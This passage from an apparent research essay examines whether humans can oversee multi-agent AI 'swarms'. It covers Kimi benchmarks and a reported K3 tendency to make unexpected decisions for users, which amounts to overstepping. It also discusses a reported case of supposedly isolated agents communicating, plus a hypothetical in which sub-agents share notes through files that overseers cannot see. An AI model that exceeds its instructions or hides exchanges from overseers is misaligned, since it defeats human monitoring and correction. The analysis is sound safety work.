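Premise 3, that an overseer can check the sub-questions and answers, faces a more practical difficulty. Each sub-agent keeps its own working notes and returns only the outputs relevant to the task to the orchestrator. This saves space in the orchestrator's context, but an overseer who reads only the orchestrator's text cannot see how a sub-agent reached its answer, and needs the sub-agent's own record to check it.

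### How the trained orchestrator behaves

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on two web research benchmarks, BrowseComp and WideSearch, and on its own set of tasks.

| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's internal test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The swarm's gain on BrowseComp is 17.8 points, but a single agent that discarded its history when it ran out of context scored 74.9. Most of the gain may therefore come from coping with limited context, which does not require skilful delegation. On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

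These comparisons show what the trained swarm can do, but they don't include a swarm from before the orchestrator was trained. Moonshot does report that both accuracy and the number of sub-agents working at once rose during training. This shows that the model delegated more, but it is little evidence of whether a person would have chosen or understood the sub-tasks. The announcement's examples of sub-agents have easily understood names, such as "AI Researcher" and "Fact Checker", but the instructions they receive could still be unclear.

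Outside researchers have tested K2.5 in a different system. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds. The orchestrators could not use tools or answer on their own, and part of each task was hidden from them. The sub-agents ran on smaller models from other companies.

K2.5 kept more sub-agents running at once than any other orchestrator, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time as K2.5 with slightly fewer sub-agents. K2.5 came ninth out of ten in average accuracy, but second on two of the tasks that depend most on delegation, diagnosing system failures and exploring an unknown map.

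We would expect this pattern if the reward for launching sub-agents had given K2.5 a lasting tendency to launch them. But there are other possible explanations. Qwen3.5-397B, from a different company, also ran unusually many sub-agents at once, and Gao and colleagues suggest that both models readily run tasks in parallel when the prompt encourages it. K2.5 was also working with unfamiliar sub-agents in an unfamiliar program. The test cannot separate these causes without a version of K2.5 from before its orchestrator training.

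A more general result from the same test bears on premise 4, the step from safe calls to a safe tree. A language model scored how well each orchestrator split the task, assigned the parts and combined the replies. Orchestrators consistently scored lowest on combining the replies, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that whole-book summaries were rated worse than the steps that produced them.

Moonshot has released K2.5's final weights, so outsiders can run the orchestrator and record its sub-tasks. To measure drift, they would also need a version from just before the orchestrator's training. Even then, other parts of the training could have changed how K2.5 writes. For example, Moonshot rewards its models for using fewer tokens. When it tried one such method on the earlier K2 Thinking model, output fell by 25–30% with little loss of performance, and repeated checks became much rarer. If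 K2.5's messages to its sub-agents were terse, this reward would be as plausible a cause as the training to delegate.

### Later Kimi models

Moonshot raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and has since moved the swarm to Kimi K3. On its help page, Moonshot still describes the method as training only the "coach" and freezing the "players". The page covers several generations of the product, so it is weak evidence that Moonshot used the same training for K3.

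The abstract of the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks. According to Diogenes / Oratis's study notes on the report, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained nine specialist models with reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one. If the specialists included trained orchestrators, the final model learned delegation from models trained on reward. Any drift in the specialists could then carry over to the final model, even though the last step resembles imitation.

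Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), includes one example of delegation, in which more than 20 sub-agents helped analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. Moonshot does not explain in the post how K3 learned to delegate, but it lists two limitations that matter for call trees.

One is "excessive proactiveness". When K3 meets a small problem or an unclear request, it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasises long, difficult tasks, which is plausible, but the launch post includes no experiment that tests it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that sub-questions are often unclear, so a sub-agent with this tendency might answer a different question from the one its parent needed answered.

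The other limitation is that K3's output may become highly unstable if it takes over a session that another model began, or if the surrounding program doesn't pass back K3's own earlier reasoning. This resembles the drop in performance that can follow when one member of a trained team is replaced. K3 evidently depends on receiving earlier text in the form it saw during training. The format alone could explain the instability, so this is not evidence of a private language.

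K3.1 Pro followed in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot gave it substantially more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task at once. Training on a wide range of tasks may discourage narrow conventions, as it did for the agents that Jha and colleagues trained, but nobody has reported testing this in Kimi's swarm.

### Codex and Claude Code

By May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published much more about how people can use several agents than about how the models learned to work together. Zhang found that neither company had disclosed whether it used reinforcement learning to train agents to coordinate. Both have since released new models, so the finding may be out of date.

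The lack of disclosure does not mean that no such training took place. A company might train its model inside a program that lets the model launch sub-agents, and reward it only for finishing the job. The reward would then shape how the model delegates, even if nobody intended to train delegation.

The survey's most detailed example of teamwork comes from Anthropic. Sixteen copies of Claude worked in parallel on a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. They wrote about 100,000 lines of code over roughly 2,000 sessions. The project shows that the copies could sustain a long joint effort, but a model with good instructions and general skill can do this without any training in teamwork. Even with a full record of the project, readers could not tell whether instructions, general skill or teamwork training mattered most, and companies rarely publish full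 records. Moonshot's announcement, for example, links to "representative" runs that the company chose.

Anthropic has warned that sub-agents make it harder for users to understand a task in progress and change its course. Zhang found no work in the surveyed literature on training systems to be easier to steer. Developers therefore have rewards for accuracy, speed and parallel work, but no established reward for keeping it possible for a person to step in.

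### When isolated agents can communicate

Several arguments for call trees assume that calls cannot see each other's work. In August 2026 the evaluator METR reported that a large group of OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating. METR did not show that these agents formed a recursive program, in which parent calls write questions for child calls.

The finding still matters for recursive programs because a fresh context for each call separates only what the calls read at the start. Agents that can browse the web, save files or run code may have other ways to exchange information. Suppose that in the shop, the call for letters 31–60 can open a file where the call for letters 61–90 keeps its notes. If the notes show that the second call missed a complaint, the first could add one to its own count. The parent would receive two ordinary numbers and get a correct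 total, and an overseer who read every sub-question and reply would find no sign of the exchange.

Yang and colleagues' result about isolated contexts would not apply to such a tree, because it assumes that a call's answer depends only on the text it receives. Freezing the sub-agents would not isolate them, since a frozen model can still read a shared file. To rely on isolation, a developer would have to restrict the tools and storage that the calls share, and check the record of what each call opened.
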